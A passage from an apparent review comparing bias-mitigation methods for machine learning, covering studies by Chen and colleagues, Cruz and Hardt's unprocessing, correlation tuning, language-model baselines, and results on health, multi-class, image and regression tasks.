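No family wins on every dataset and every criterion. The strongest result favours post-processing. On large tabular datasets, setting group-specific thresholds on the most accurate model did at least as well on equalized odds as every other method tested. But a lender can use these thresholds only if it is allowed to use each applicant's group. Post-processing also looks poor in other large comparisons. Much of this disagreement arises because researchers tested different methods under the same name.

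### Seventeen methods on eight tasks

Chen and colleagues ran the broadest of the older comparisons. They count 17 methods because they ran three of their 12 algorithms with two or three fairness targets each. Ten of the algorithms come from AIF360. The other two are FairSMOTE and Fairway, which deletes ambiguous training examples and then searches for a model that balances performance and fairness.

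The eight tasks come from Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, Bank Marketing and MEPS. Chen and colleagues used seven base models: logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest and four neural networks. One method didn't support two of the tasks, which left 938 combinations of method, task and model. They ran each combination on 50 random splits and scored it on 11 measures of performance and four of fairness.

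| Result | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Performance fell significantly (average of 11 measures) | 53% |
| Accuracy fell significantly | 66% |
| Fairness improved significantly (average of 4 measures) | 46% |
| Gap in selection rates shrank significantly | 59% |
| Gap in error rates shrank significantly | 24% |
| Performance and fairness both got worse | 25% |

Some of the falls in performance were unavoidable. The 11 measures include the shares of good and bad outcomes that the model identifies. A method that approves more people usually raises the first and lowers the second, so one of the two nearly always gets worse. But accuracy fell more often than the average measure, so mitigation also harmed performance in ways this trade-off doesn't explain.

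Chen and colleagues scored the trade-offs with Fairea to look for the best method overall. They used 15 pairs of performance and fairness measures for each task and base model, which gives 840 scenarios. The table shows how often each method had the best trade-off, counting ties.

| Family | Entries | Best trade-off, from worst entry to best |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-processing | 5 | 6% to 27% of scenarios |
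| In-processing | 4 | 8% to 18% |
| Post-processing | 7 | 0% to 23% |
| Fairway (pre- and in-processing) | 1 | 30% |

No method performed best in every comparison. The gap between the best and worst pre-processing methods was larger than the gap between any two families, so a lender could have predicted little about a method's performance from its family.

The ranking also depends on whether the lender wants the best result or a low risk of harm. Reweighing beat Fairea's baseline in 77% of runs, more than any other method, but had the best trade-off in only 13% of scenarios. Learning Fair Representations improved fairness most often, in 71% of cases, but caused a large drop in performance in 89%.

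Results varied just as much between tasks. Optimized pre-processing, which learns how to randomly alter features and labels, had the best trade-off in 77% of scenarios on COMPAS with sex as the sensitive attribute, but never on Adult or German Credit. Results also depended on the fairness target. When Chen and colleagues set reject-option classification to equalize selection rates, it worsened both accuracy and the gap in selection rates in 1.3% of runs, compared with 32% when they set it to equalize average odds.

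### Unprocessing

*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, by André Cruz and Moritz Hardt, identifies two errors in earlier comparisons with post-processing. Researchers often compared methods that used different base models, and they required post-processing to equalize error rates exactly while allowing other methods to leave a gap. Hardt co-wrote the 2016 paper that introduced this kind of post-processing, so he has a stake in the result, but the code and the results for every model are public.

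Unprocessing helps researchers compare methods that use different base models. Suppose model A, trained without a fairness constraint, has 82% accuracy and an equalized odds violation of 30 points. Model B, trained with a constraint, has 79% accuracy and a violation of 8 points. Neither is better on both measures. To unprocess B, a researcher keeps its scores but chooses the threshold for each group that gives the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. If B then reaches 81% accuracy, its scores are slightly worse than A's. The researcher can now use group thresholds to lower A's violation to 8 points and check whether A's accuracy is still at least 79%.

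Unprocessing barely changes an ordinary model. If a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of repayment in every group, the most accurate threshold is the same for everyone. The procedure mainly affects models whose training pushed their decisions away from that threshold.

Cruz and Hardt applied the idea to each dataset as follows:

1. They trained 1,000 models on 60% of the data, with 50 random settings for each of 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method.
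2. They unprocessed all 1,000 models on a validation set and picked the most accurate, without considering fairness.
3. They took that model's scores and found the most accurate group thresholds with a violation of at most r. They repeated this for r = 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on, up to the violation of the unprocessed model.
4. They compared the resulting trade-off curve with the original 1,000 models on a test set.

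Step 3 is a small linear program. For each group s, it chooses a false positive rate FPRₛ and a true positive rate TPRₛ that the group's scores can achieve. It minimizes the share of people whom the model misclassifies,

Σₛ [nₛ FPRₛ + pₛ(1 − TPRₛ)],

where nₛ and pₛ are the shares of all people who belong to group s and have a negative or positive outcome. The constraint is that neither rate may differ by more than r between any two groups. When r = 0, every group must have the same pair of rates, which can force the lender to randomize decisions in all groups but one. In one example that Cruz and Hardt give, allowing a gap of 5 points removes the need for randomization.

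The 20 combinations included four ordinary algorithms: gradient-boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. The pre-processing methods were Learning Fair Representations and Fairlearn's correlation remover. The in-processing methods were the exponentiated gradient reduction, its grid search version and FairGBM, which adds fairness constraints to boosted trees. Cruz and Hardt tested the five folktables tasks with four racial groups and again with two, and MEPS with three. In total, they tested 11,000 models on six datasets.

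In all 11 evaluations, thresholds on the single most accurate model matched or beat every other model, within 95% confidence intervals, even though each rival combination had 50 models with which to find a good trade-off. Among the rivals, exponentiated gradient reduction and FairGBM did best, and both pre-processing methods did poorly.

With four racial groups, the most accurate model on each of the five folktables tasks used boosted trees, but on three tasks it also used a fairness method: the correlation remover for commuting time and employment, and grid search for moving house. Cruz and Hardt suggest that fairness methods may sometimes gain accuracy because they use more computing power. A lender following their advice should therefore include models that use fairness methods among the candidates, even if it plans to set the thresholds afterwards.

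The result covers only equalized odds, so it doesn't show that thresholds are best for demographic parity. It is also less certain for small datasets such as MEPS, which had 23,380 training rows and wide confidence intervals.

### Why the two studies disagree

In the study by Chen and colleagues, equalized odds post-processing had the best trade-off in only 4% of scenarios. But they used AIF360's version, which flips yes-or-no predictions at random until the error rates match. Unlike thresholds on scores, this version can't treat borderline applicants differently from clear ones or leave a small gap in error rates.

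The other post-processing results fit this explanation. Calibrated equalized odds, which also changes predictions at random, had the best trade-off in 0% to 7% of scenarios, depending on its target. Reject-option classification, which changes only uncertain decisions, did so in 17% to 23%. These results don't prove the explanation, because the methods also differ in other ways.

The base models differed as well. Chen and colleagues ran their logistic regressions, support vector machines and random forests with default settings and didn't test boosted trees. Cruz and Hardt first searched for the most accurate scores. This should help thresholds more than it helps any other method, since thresholds can't improve the scores.

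The studies also measured performance differently. Chen and colleagues averaged over several fairness measures and counted wins, so a method that is excellent on one criterion and bad on the others gets a mediocre result. Cruz and Hardt used one criterion and plotted the whole trade-off curve. Their approach is more informative for a lender that has already chosen equalized odds. A lender that hasn't chosen a criterion can learn from Chen and colleagues that a good result on one may not carry over to another.

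### How far tuning narrows the gaps

A ranking can also reflect how well researchers tuned each method. In *Different Horses for Different Courses*, Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested this with the code of the Fair Fairness Benchmark, which had found that the HSIC penalty gave the best overall trade-off. They applied seven in-processing methods to seven tabular datasets, trying seven combinations of batch size, learning rate and network size for each dataset. They also varied the random seed and ran each method at three strengths.

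On Adult, HSIC did best under the benchmark's original settings. Under other settings, Prejudice Remover and DiffDP (a penalty on the demographic parity gap) did as well or better. With large batches and a high learning rate, most of the methods that did well elsewhere failed to converge, while adversarial debiasing and LAFTR produced good fairness scores.

HSIC also lost its lead on COMPAS and German Credit. It estimates dependence by comparing pairs of people within a batch, and training on these small datasets used small batches. The benchmark's combined results hid this weakness because most of its datasets were large.

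Ganesh and colleagues then kept only the runs on each method's trade-off curve. Several methods were competitive on almost every dataset, and all seven were on German Credit. This is probably partly luck, because they selected the best runs across random seeds as well as settings. German Credit is also so small that real differences would be hard to detect. Still, a method's lead is a poor reason to prefer it if changing the learning rate removes that lead.

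The study can't rank the families because all seven of its methods are in-processing. It does show that one untuned method represents its family poorly. That criticism applies less to Cruz and Hardt, who tried 50 settings for every combination.

### Correlation tuning

*Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, from December 2025, proposes a pre-processing method called correlation tuning. It changes the recorded group of some people in the training data and leaves their labels and other features alone. In the earlier example of 100 borrowers, 40 of 60 men and 10 of 40 women repaid. The simple version of the method relabels some of the men who repaid as women until sex and repayment are uncorrelated. The number to relabel is

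(40 × 30 − 20 × 10) / (20 + 30) = 20.

The training data then contain 40 "men", 20 of whom repaid, and 60 "women", 30 of whom repaid. A second version searches for the share of people to relabel that gives the best total score on two performance measures and three fairness gaps.

The study compared both versions with five other methods on ten tasks and six base models, including two kinds of boosted trees, with 20 splits each. For some of the methods, the table gives the share of cases in which each one beat Fairea's baseline.

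| Method | Beat the baseline |
|---|---|
| Correlation tuning, with search | 79.9% |
| Correlation tuning, simple version | 79.2% |
| MirrorFair | 76.7% |
| LTDD | 61.9% |

This shows that a fast pre-processing method can compete with more complicated ones. On Adult, the simple version took no measurable extra time, while FairSMOTE increased the running time from 4 seconds to 196. But the lead over MirrorFair is small, and the method's inventors ran the comparison. The version with the search also optimizes the same three gaps the study uses to score it. The comparison left out group thresholds and all in-processing methods, so it doesn't show which family is best.

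Correlation tuning changes only the column that records the group, so it has no effect on a model that doesn't use that column. Unlike reweighing, it therefore can't help a lender that must keep the sensitive attribute out of its model.

The study also measured side effects on a second sensitive attribute, such as race when the method targets sex. FairSMOTE and a similar method, FairGenerate, roughly doubled the gap in selection rates for the second attribute. Correlation tuning, MirrorFair, LTDD and FairMask changed it by less than 2%.

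Papers also disagree about which family some methods belong to. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* says that post-processing generally works better than pre-processing, and gives MAAT, FairMask and MirrorFair as examples of post-processing. Li and colleagues classify FairMask as pre-processing and the other two as ensembles, which combine several models. Under their labels, none of the three methods is evidence for post-processing.

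### Traditional methods against language models

In April 2026, Li and colleagues published their comparison of eight traditional methods on six tasks. The tasks pair Adult and COMPAS each with sex and race, and a dataset of credit card defaults with sex and age. The table extends the earlier results for sex on Adult to more methods and to COMPAS. "Gap" is the difference in selection rates, in percentage points.

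| Method | Family | Adult: accuracy | Adult: gap | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | | 84.9% | 18.1 | 64.6% | 28.4 |
| Correlation tuning | pre | 84.5% | 13.3 | 65.1% | 6.0 |
| LTDD | pre | 84.4% | 13.3 | 65.2% | 7.3 |
| Adversarial debiasing | in | 84.1% | 4.8 | 65.0% | 34.8 |
| Equalized odds post-processing | post | 82.6% | 10.5 | 60.9% | 4.0 |
| Reject-option classification | post | 77.6% | 3.6 | 64.7% | 5.7 |
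| MirrorFair | ensemble | 84.7% | 13.0 | 64.8% | 14.5 |

On Adult, adversarial debiasing has by far the best trade-off between accuracy and this gap. On COMPAS, it widens the gap, while reject-option classification and both pre-processing methods remove most of the gap without reducing accuracy.

Equalized odds post-processing looks better on the criterion it targets, with the lowest average odds difference of the eight methods on four of the six tasks. Its accuracy on those four tasks was 0.9 to 4.1 points lower than without mitigation, as one would expect from a method that flips predictions at random.

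Correlation tuning did well again. Averaged over the six tasks, it reduced the gap in selection rates from 15.4 points to 6.1 and left accuracy almost unchanged. MirrorFair reduced the gap to 10.4. However, two of Li's co-authors, Ying Xiao and Jie Zhang, helped develop correlation tuning, so this isn't an independent replication.

Li and colleagues mainly set out to compare traditional methods with language models. They described each person in words and asked GPT-4o-mini for a prediction, usually after showing it 16 examples. They tried eight ways of choosing or altering the examples to improve fairness. On average, the traditional methods' gap in selection rates was 48% smaller and their accuracy was 11% higher. Their advantage was statistically significant in 13 of 18 fairness comparisons and 20 of 24 performance comparisons. The conclusion held on the Adult dataset with GPT-5 and three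 other advanced models, although stronger models have appeared since.

The language models had much less information in this comparison, since the traditional methods learned from the whole training set. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models on all the training data, most of the difference disappeared. The fine-tuned models did significantly better than traditional methods in 9 of the 24 performance comparisons, but in none of the 18 fairness comparisons. Fine-tuning cost an average of $8.32 and took an average of 1.1 hours for each task and strategy.

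On Adult, ordinary fine-tuning gave GPT-4o-mini an accuracy of 87.1%, compared with 84.9% for the unmitigated traditional models. If Cruz and Hardt are right that accurate scores matter most, the next experiment should set group thresholds on the fine-tuned model's scores. It should also include boosted trees, which Li and colleagues left out and which may be just as accurate and cost much less.

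### Does in-processing usually give the best trade-off?

The comparisons above don't support the general claim that in-processing typically achieves the best trade-off. Ferrara makes that claim in a doctoral thesis from June 2026 but cites no experiment for it.

Cruz and Hardt found that thresholds did at least as well as all three in-processing methods on every task. In Chen and colleagues' study, none of the five entries with the most wins was purely in-processing, although the top entry, Fairway, has an in-processing step. Li and colleagues tested only one in-processing method, which was the best on Adult and the worst on COMPAS.

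Ferrara's reason, that in-processing optimizes accuracy and fairness together, also loses force when training is unstable or overfits, as in the earlier examples.

In-processing may be the best family when thresholds are ruled out. Cruz and Hardt found that the exponentiated gradient reduction and FairGBM had much better trade-offs than the two pre-processing methods they tested. In ABCFair, an in-processing penalty also did best when the output was a probability. But Cruz and Hardt didn't test reweighing, LTDD or correlation tuning. Their data also include race as a feature, so the ranking could change for a model that cannot use it.

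### The case for each family

Pre-processing is the easiest family to add to an existing system. Reweighing is a sensible first attempt because it takes almost no work and seldom harms performance much. In the study by Chen and colleagues, it significantly reduced performance in 27% of cases, the lowest share of any method. After reweighing, the lender has to check how much of the gap remains. Pre-processing also suits an organization that prepares data for others but can't control how they train their models.

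In-processing makes most sense when the lender controls training and either needs fair probabilities or can't use the group at prediction time. Training time varies widely within the family. In Cruz and Hardt's experiments, the two reductions took 10 to 100 times as long as ordinary training. Penalties add less time. On a large census dataset, Ganesh and colleagues trained an ordinary network in 6 minutes 45 seconds, one with the DiffDP penalty in 6 minutes 50 seconds, and one with HSIC in about 10 minutes.

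In-processing can also make individual decisions more arbitrary. Ganesh and colleagues measured the share of people whose prediction changes between models trained the same way with similar accuracy. On Adult, that share was 17% for ordinary training, 28% for HSIC, 30% for DiffDP and 47% for adversarial debiasing. If two methods have similar trade-offs, a lender has good reason to choose the one whose decisions depend less on the random seed.

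Post-processing with group thresholds has the strongest evidence for equalized odds on large tabular datasets, and it is the easiest to adjust. If a lender decides to allow a gap of 5 points between groups instead of 2, it can solve the linear program again in a few seconds without retraining the model. However, the lender needs permission to use each new applicant's group.

That permission can be worth a lot of accuracy. For the 100 borrowers, the job rule (approving everyone with a full-time job) makes 20 mistakes and leaves a gap of 38 points in approval rates. Suppose the lender wants to halve the gap:

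| | Rule | Expected mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Group not available | Use the job rule half the time, and otherwise approve everyone | 35 |
| Group available | Use the job rule, but also approve about 8 of the 26 women without full-time jobs, chosen at random | 26.5 |

Without using group membership, the lender can't do better than the first rule with any family of methods. Better features would reduce the difference, and a criterion other than demographic parity would change it, but some difference will often remain.

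If a lender cannot use group membership at prediction time, it cannot apply correlation tuning, group thresholds, reject-option classification or the disparate impact remover. That leaves reweighing, the reductions, adversarial debiasing and fairness penalties. The large comparisons above weren't designed to rank these methods under that restriction, so the lender should compare them on its own data, with the same features and tuning budget for each.

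## Whether the results carry over to health data, several classes, text and images

The comparisons above cover yes-or-no predictions from tables, mostly about income, loans or crime. Their rankings mostly don't carry over to health data, images or predictions with several classes, where other methods do better and the best method often changes with the dataset. None of the studies below properly tests the strongest result from those comparisons, that group-specific thresholds do well on equalized odds.

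### Health: a best method in each family

Bias mitigation is difficult with health data because samples are often small and outcomes are often rare. Chen and colleagues found worse trade-offs on imbalanced datasets than on balanced ones.

Criscuolo, Salnitri and Martinenghi (2026), in *FAIR-CARE*, compared 12 methods from AIF360 and Fairlearn: five pre-processing, three in-processing and four post-processing. Their seven datasets cover diabetes, strokes, sepsis, AIDS, heart attacks and Alzheimer's disease, and contain between 677 and 73,450 people. Counting each sensitive attribute separately gives 11 tasks. They used six base models, measured 11 kinds of gap between two groups, and counted how many of the gaps stayed below 0.15. These methods did best on that count:

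| Tasks | Pre-processing | In-processing | Post-processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tasks with a rare outcome, unequal groups or both | Optimized pre-processing | Prejudice Remover | Equalized odds post-processing |
| One task with a balanced outcome (diabetes in US hospitals) | Reweighing | Exponentiated gradient | Fairlearn's group thresholds |

Equalized odds post-processing rarely had the best trade-off on the older tabular tasks. It wins here partly because the count of wins leaves out accuracy. On average, the winning methods lowered both accuracy and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by about 10 points.

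Some results were much worse than the averages. In the heart attack data, optimized pre-processing brought 9 of the 11 gaps below the limit, up from between 4 and 6. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 94.6%, but the share of deaths that the model predicted fell from 95.9% to 35.8%. Equalized odds post-processing did less damage in the AIDS data, with race as the sensitive attribute. It raised the number of gaps below the limit from 5 to 10 and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 84.4%.

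Counting small gaps between groups is a poor way to rank methods when the outcome is rare. In the stroke data, 5% of patients in each group had a stroke. One of the 11 metrics compares the share of each group that had a stroke the model missed. If a model missed every stroke in one group and none in the other, the gap would be only 5 percentage points, well within the limit.

The evidence that the top methods are better is also weak. Most differences between methods were not statistically significant, especially among the in-processing methods. No in-processing method significantly improved fairness on the most skewed tasks. The methods also didn't all use the same data. Optimized pre-processing used only the five features most correlated with the outcome. Learning Fair Representations, which had the highest accuracy, used a balanced subset of about 1,000 people and was given extra tuning,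 while most other methods ran with default settings.

Criscuolo and colleagues suggest, based on the US diabetes data, that a good model may need no mitigation, because between 9 and 11 of the gaps were small from the start. But predicting the more common outcome for every patient would be 57% accurate, while the best model reached 61.6% and the decision tree only 54.0%. A model that has learned this little has few ways to treat the groups differently.

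### Health: single and combined methods

*Accuracy-fairness trade-off in ML for healthcare* (Dehghani, Paiva and colleagues, 2025) found that a different family of methods performed best on each of its three tasks. It tested methods from all three families, alone and in combination, using metrics for groups and individuals.

| Task | Best method | Family | Improvement in fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
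| Breast cancer diagnosis | Adversarial debiasing | in | 95%, with no loss of accuracy |
| Stroke prediction | Reweighing | pre | 41% |
| Alzheimer's detection | Reject-option classification | post | nearly 50% |

These percentages are relative, so they can't show which improvement matters most to patients. Cutting a gap from 20 points to 10 is a 50% improvement, and so is cutting it from 2 points to 1. Combining methods from different stages didn't consistently help, and gains in fairness often came with lower accuracy. *FairHealthGrid*, by an overlapping team (Paiva, Dehghani and colleagues), sorted results on three healthcare datasets into Fairea's five regions and also found no universal solution.

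The earlier paper *Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction* (2022) reported better results. Reweighing, the disparate impact remover and a third method substantially improved fairness in four study populations without reducing accuracy.

The most discouraging results come from *FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026), which tested 12 methods with seven base models. Three of the methods were pre-processing, five in-processing and four post-processing. The models predicted strokes within two years among 11,160 Americans with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and the study measured gaps between groups defined by race and sex together.

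| | Single methods | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reduced the equalized odds gap | 22.3% | 26.2% |
| Average change in that gap | +7.2 points | +16.3 points |
| Runs that reduced the selection-rate gap | 27.4% | 26.2% |
| Average change in that gap | +6.1 points | +15.9 points |
| Average change in accuracy | −1.5 points | −2.6 points |

Mitigation therefore widened the gaps on average, and combining methods more than doubled the increase. Souligne and colleagues still emphasize the best combinations. A random forest with reweighing and an ensemble trained on balanced samples cut the equalized odds gap from 6.3 points to 1.4, with accuracy almost unchanged. But the best result from many runs is partly due to chance, and the random forest already had the smallest gaps of the seven base models.

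The same methods usually worked on synthetic data. On average, single methods reduced the equalized odds gap by 1.8 points and accuracy by 0.4, while combinations reduced the gap by 3.3 points and accuracy by 2.1. Souligne and colleagues built each synthetic dataset around a type of bias that one of the methods corrects. A hospital doesn't know which type of bias its data contain, so the results on real stroke data are a better guide to what it should expect.

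So many methods may have failed in the stroke study because the training and test patients differed. The training patients came from different states and earlier years, and their stroke rate was 7.1%, compared with 14.8% for the test patients. A correction fitted to one population may not suit another, as Ding and colleagues found when they moved models between states.

The gaps are also noisy. The test set included 679 Black patients. If their stroke rate was about average, roughly 50 Black women and 50 Black men had strokes, and a true positive rate measured on 50 people has a standard error of up to 7 points. The decision tree's original equalized odds gap was 100 points, so an error rate was 0% in one group and 100% in another. That is implausible if every group included dozens of stroke patients, so at least one of the measured groups was probably very small.

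### How several classes change the constraints

A lender might choose between a full loan, a small loan and a refusal. Suppose it makes these decisions:

| | Full loan | Small loan | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Women | 20% | 50% | 30% |

If "approved" means any loan, demographic parity holds because the lender approves 70% of each group. With three classes, it fails because it requires equal shares in every column, and the gap for full loans is 30 percentage points.

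Equalized odds becomes much more demanding as the number of classes grows, because the groups must have the same chance of receiving each possible prediction for each true class. With K classes and two groups, demographic parity requires K − 1 separate equalities and equalized odds requires K(K − 1). These numbers are 1 and 2 for a binary decision, and 4 and 20 for five classes.

Each equality between groups is also estimated from fewer people. One dataset in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* has 1,490 people in five obesity classes. In ten-fold cross-validation, each test set has 149 people, or about 30 per class. Even if the two groups were the same size, each rate would depend on about 15 people, and one person would change it by almost 7 percentage points.

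These constraints treat classes as unordered, so changing a woman's outcome from a full loan to a small one counts as much as changing it to a refusal, although a refusal hurts her more. If the classes are ranges of a number, a method designed for regression may suit the task better.

#### Extending the reduction

The generalised method keeps the exponentiated gradient game between a classifier and a set of Lagrange multipliers, which penalise violations of the fairness constraints, but gives each person a score for every class. The score starts at +1 for the true class and −1 for the others, and the method then adds an adjustment for each constraint. The class with the highest score becomes the person's training label, unless no score is positive, in which case the true label stays. The largest absolute score becomes the person's training weight.

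The algorithm trains the base model on one label and one weight per person, which can describe the costs completely when there are two classes but not when there are three. Suppose a woman's true class is "small loan" and the fairness adjustments add 2.5 to her score for a full loan. Her scores are then 1.5 for a full loan, 1 for a small loan and −1 for a refusal. The algorithm trains the base model to give her a full loan, with a weight of 1.5, which leaves out that a small loan would be nearly as good and a refusal much worse. The convergence proof assumes that the base model finds nearly the best classifier for the full set of costs, but training on only a label and a weight doesn't guarantee this.

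The method can also impose demographic parity and equalized odds together. For a binary decision, let t and f be the true and false positive rates, which equalized odds makes the same in both groups. If a share b of a group would repay, its selection rate is f + b(t − f). When b differs between groups, the selection rates can match only if t equals f, so the lender would have to approve good payers and defaulters equally often. In practice the method allows small violations and finds a compromise. On Adult, the combined version reduced the selection-rate gap from 18.5 points to 7.7 and the equal opportunity gap from 14.0 to 11.9. The ordinary reduction for demographic parity cut the selection-rate gap to 1.8 but raised the equal opportunity gap to 26.9.

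### Results with several classes

The paper tests the method on seven multi-class datasets with three to six classes, as well as on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. It compares the method with one from each of the other families. DEMV, a pre-processing method, resamples the training data, an approach similar to reweighing. Blackbox, a post-processing method, extends the linear program for equalized odds to several classes. The table averages the results for logistic regression over the seven multi-class datasets. The gaps are in percentage points and are the largest for any class.

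| Method | Family | Accuracy | Gap in predicted shares | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | | 57.5% | 16.8 | 32.6 |
| DEMV | pre | 57.1% | 12.9 | 26.6 |
| Generalised method, demographic parity | in | 56.2% | 7.5 | 24.0 |
| Generalised method, equalized odds | in | 57.5% | 11.5 | 21.9 |
| Generalised method, both | in | 56.6% | 9.4 | 19.5 |
| Blackbox | post | 34.6% | 23.3 | 47.5 |

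The in-processing method did best on average, but the accuracy it lost varied. On a dataset about crime rates in US communities, the version for demographic parity cut the gap in predicted shares from 38.2 points to 19.3 and lowered accuracy from 47.4% to 34.3%. The paper gives 92% as the largest improvement in fairness, but in its detailed multi-class results, the largest reduction from an unmitigated model is 87%, on the same crime data with boosted trees.

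Blackbox did so badly that its result is weak evidence about post-processing. On five of the seven datasets, it was less accurate than always predicting the most common class, a strategy that would satisfy equalized odds perfectly. Either the implementation failed or its settings were unsuitable.

The best method also depended on the base model. DEMV did best with random forests, and the generalised method did best with boosted trees. But the results for trees look unreliable. Boosted trees were 99.6% accurate at predicting women's choice of contraception and 100% accurate on the law school data, where logistic regression reached 60.6% and 66.6%. Such a large difference suggests that some feature contains the answer. The largest loss of accuracy, from 99.6% to 79.0%, was on the contraception data, so it may not be a realistic estimate of how much accuracy mitigation loses.

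The choice of datasets is another weakness. One of the seven is for predicting wine quality, with the type of wine as the "sensitive attribute". Researchers can use it to test whether an algorithm satisfies its constraints, but not whether the algorithm helps people.

### Images and the no-harm test

For images, an ordinary model with well-chosen training settings is often the strongest competitor to bias mitigation methods. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared mitigation methods on seven datasets: four with photographs of people, two with images of skin lesions, and one with images of birds against misleading backgrounds.

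They measured gaps in accuracy, selection rates and error rates, and results for the worst-off group. They also required "fairness without harm", meaning that no group may do worse than under the ordinary model, which rules out levelling down.

The test is only as strict as the ordinary model is good, so they choose that model carefully. Suppose that three ordinary models have accuracies of 90% and 80%, 88% and 84%, and 84% and 85% for two groups. The ideal point combines the best result for each group, 90% and 85%. The second model is closest to it, so it becomes the baseline. A mitigated model then falls into one of four zones:

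| Zone | Change from the baseline | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | both groups gain | 89% and 87% |
| Sub-optimal | the worse-off group gains and the better-off group loses | 86% and 86% |
| Degradation | both groups lose | 83% and 83% |
| Unwanted | the better-off group gains and the worse-off group loses | 90% and 82% |

Ranking by accuracy gap alone would tie the second and third examples. But the zones still depend on accuracy, which can hide the errors that matter. In one of the skin datasets, 86% of lesions are benign, so a model could keep its accuracy in every group while missing more cancers and raising fewer false alarms.

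Most specialized methods did not reliably beat the ordinary baseline. The exception was data augmentation, which trains the model on randomly altered copies of the images. A composite form consistently reduced gaps without lowering performance. Among the training settings, the optimizer, learning rate and pretrained weights affected fairness most, while network depth and batch size mattered less.

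#### Data-centric and algorithmic methods

Tan and colleagues divide the methods into two categories instead of the usual three. The five data-centric methods change the training data by augmentation or sampling. The eight algorithmic methods include adversarial training, fairness penalties and separate classifiers for each group. Tan and colleagues say only that the division organizes the methods, but it also suits images. Augmentation fits poorly under "pre-processing" because it changes the data continually during training and often has no fairness goal.

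The division also makes it easy to overlook that the benchmark contains only one post-processing method. OxonFair, the threshold method of Delaney and colleagues, is in the algorithmic group even though it adjusts a model's decisions after training. One method is too few to judge how post-processing ranks against other approaches.

#### Vision-language models

Vision-language models take an image and a written question, such as whether the person in a photo has wavy hair. Tan and colleagues tested models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, along with the older CLIP and BLIP2, without training them for the tasks. The large models were more accurate on average than the image models trained for the tasks but still had gaps between groups, and larger versions were only slightly fairer, if at all. This part of the benchmark compares models rather than mitigation methods. The models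 date from 2025 or earlier, so the result may not hold for current ones.

### Text

There is too little evidence on text to rank the families of methods. Li and colleagues tested language models only on table rows rewritten as sentences. Job applications and medical notes contain names, dialect and other signals of group membership that table columns don't record. *Software Fairness Dilemma* describes levelling down in text, which is a reason to apply the no-harm test there too.

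### Which findings recur

| Comparison | Pre | In | Post | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, Criscuolo and colleagues | 5 | 3 | 4 | a different method in each family, with few significant differences |
| Health, Souligne and colleagues | 3 | 5 | 4 | some combinations, but most runs widened the gaps |
| Several classes | 1 | 1, in three versions | 1 | in-processing with logistic regression |
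| Images, Tan and colleagues | 5 data-centric | 7 | 1 | data augmentation |

The finding that recurs most clearly is that the base model matters. It mattered for Cruz and Hardt's thresholds, and Tan and colleagues found that, on images, careful training works about as well as most mitigation methods. With several classes, the best-performing method changed with the base model. Anyone testing a mitigation method should therefore tune the base model first.

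Mitigation also often makes unfairness worse outside the standard tabular datasets. On average, it widened the equalized odds gap in the stroke study, and Blackbox widened it in tasks with several classes. A hospital should measure the gaps again on patients from the place and period in which it will use the model.

The success of data augmentation with images probably won't carry over to tabular data. A slightly rotated photo of a mole still shows the same mole, but changing a loan applicant's income or debts may change whether that person would repay.

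Only the health studies test several methods from every family, and their results differ on which works best. For tasks with several classes, the results cover only one method from each family, so they rank three algorithms rather than the families themselves. A hospital or lender with such a task should include the tuned ordinary model among its candidates.

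## Measuring fairness when the prediction is a number

Selection rates and error rates count decisions and mistakes, which is hard to do when a model predicts a number. If a model predicts that one applicant can afford a loan of $50,000 and another $20,000, it has neither approved nor refused anyone. An error rate would count predictions of $49,000 and $5,000 as equally wrong for an applicant who can afford $50,000. Equalized odds compares people with the same true outcome, but in regression data a given value may occur only once, as Xi and Yu (2025) point out in *FairReweighing*.

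In the formulas below, f(X) is the model's prediction from the features X, Y is the true outcome and A is the group.

### What a cut-off loses

The easiest way to measure fairness when the prediction is a number is to call every amount above some cut-off "high" and the rest "low", then use the measures for classifiers. This ignores differences between people on the same side of the cut-off, and the result depends on where the cut-off is. When Ding and colleagues raised the income cut-off in their rebuilt Adult data and used a reduction to enforce demographic parity, the gap in true positive rates grew steadily. At high cut-offs, so few people counted as high earners that the researchers could no longer compare methods on equal opportunity. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) sorts the people in Adult into three classes by income and education, then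 converts the classes to a binary target in different ways. The gap between men and women depends heavily on the conversion, and some conversions hide substantial bias.

New York City faced this problem when it regulated automated hiring tools, many of which score candidates. Its Local Law 144 of 2021 requires independent audits. The first draft of the rules compared the groups' average scores, and a revised version compared the share of each group scoring above the median of all candidates. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) showed in *Local Law 144* that both measures can miss large differences. Suppose that scores are normally distributed around 50 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 5 in one and 15 in the other. The groups would be equal on both measures, but an employer that interviews everyone above 65 would interview 16% of the group with the wider spread and 0.1% of the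 other.

Filippi and colleagues also had the scores that ten models at a recruitment company gave to 77,460 real candidates. The company used a cut-off of 50. They checked each model by sex and by ethnicity, using the American rule of thumb that every group's selection rate should be at least four fifths of the highest group's. In 4 of the 20 checks, a cut-off at the median gave a different result from the company's cut-off, and in 3 of those it missed a violation. An auditor who knows the real cut-off should therefore use it. The measures below are for cases where nobody knows the cut-off, or where the number is the decision.

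### Full demographic parity

Suppose that a model predicts how much six applicants can afford to borrow, in thousands of dollars. Its predictions are 40, 50 and 60 in group 1, and 20, 50 and 80 in group 2. The average is 50 in both groups, but a lender that applied a cut-off would select different shares:

| Cut-off | Selected from group 1 | Selected from group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
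| 45 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 55 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
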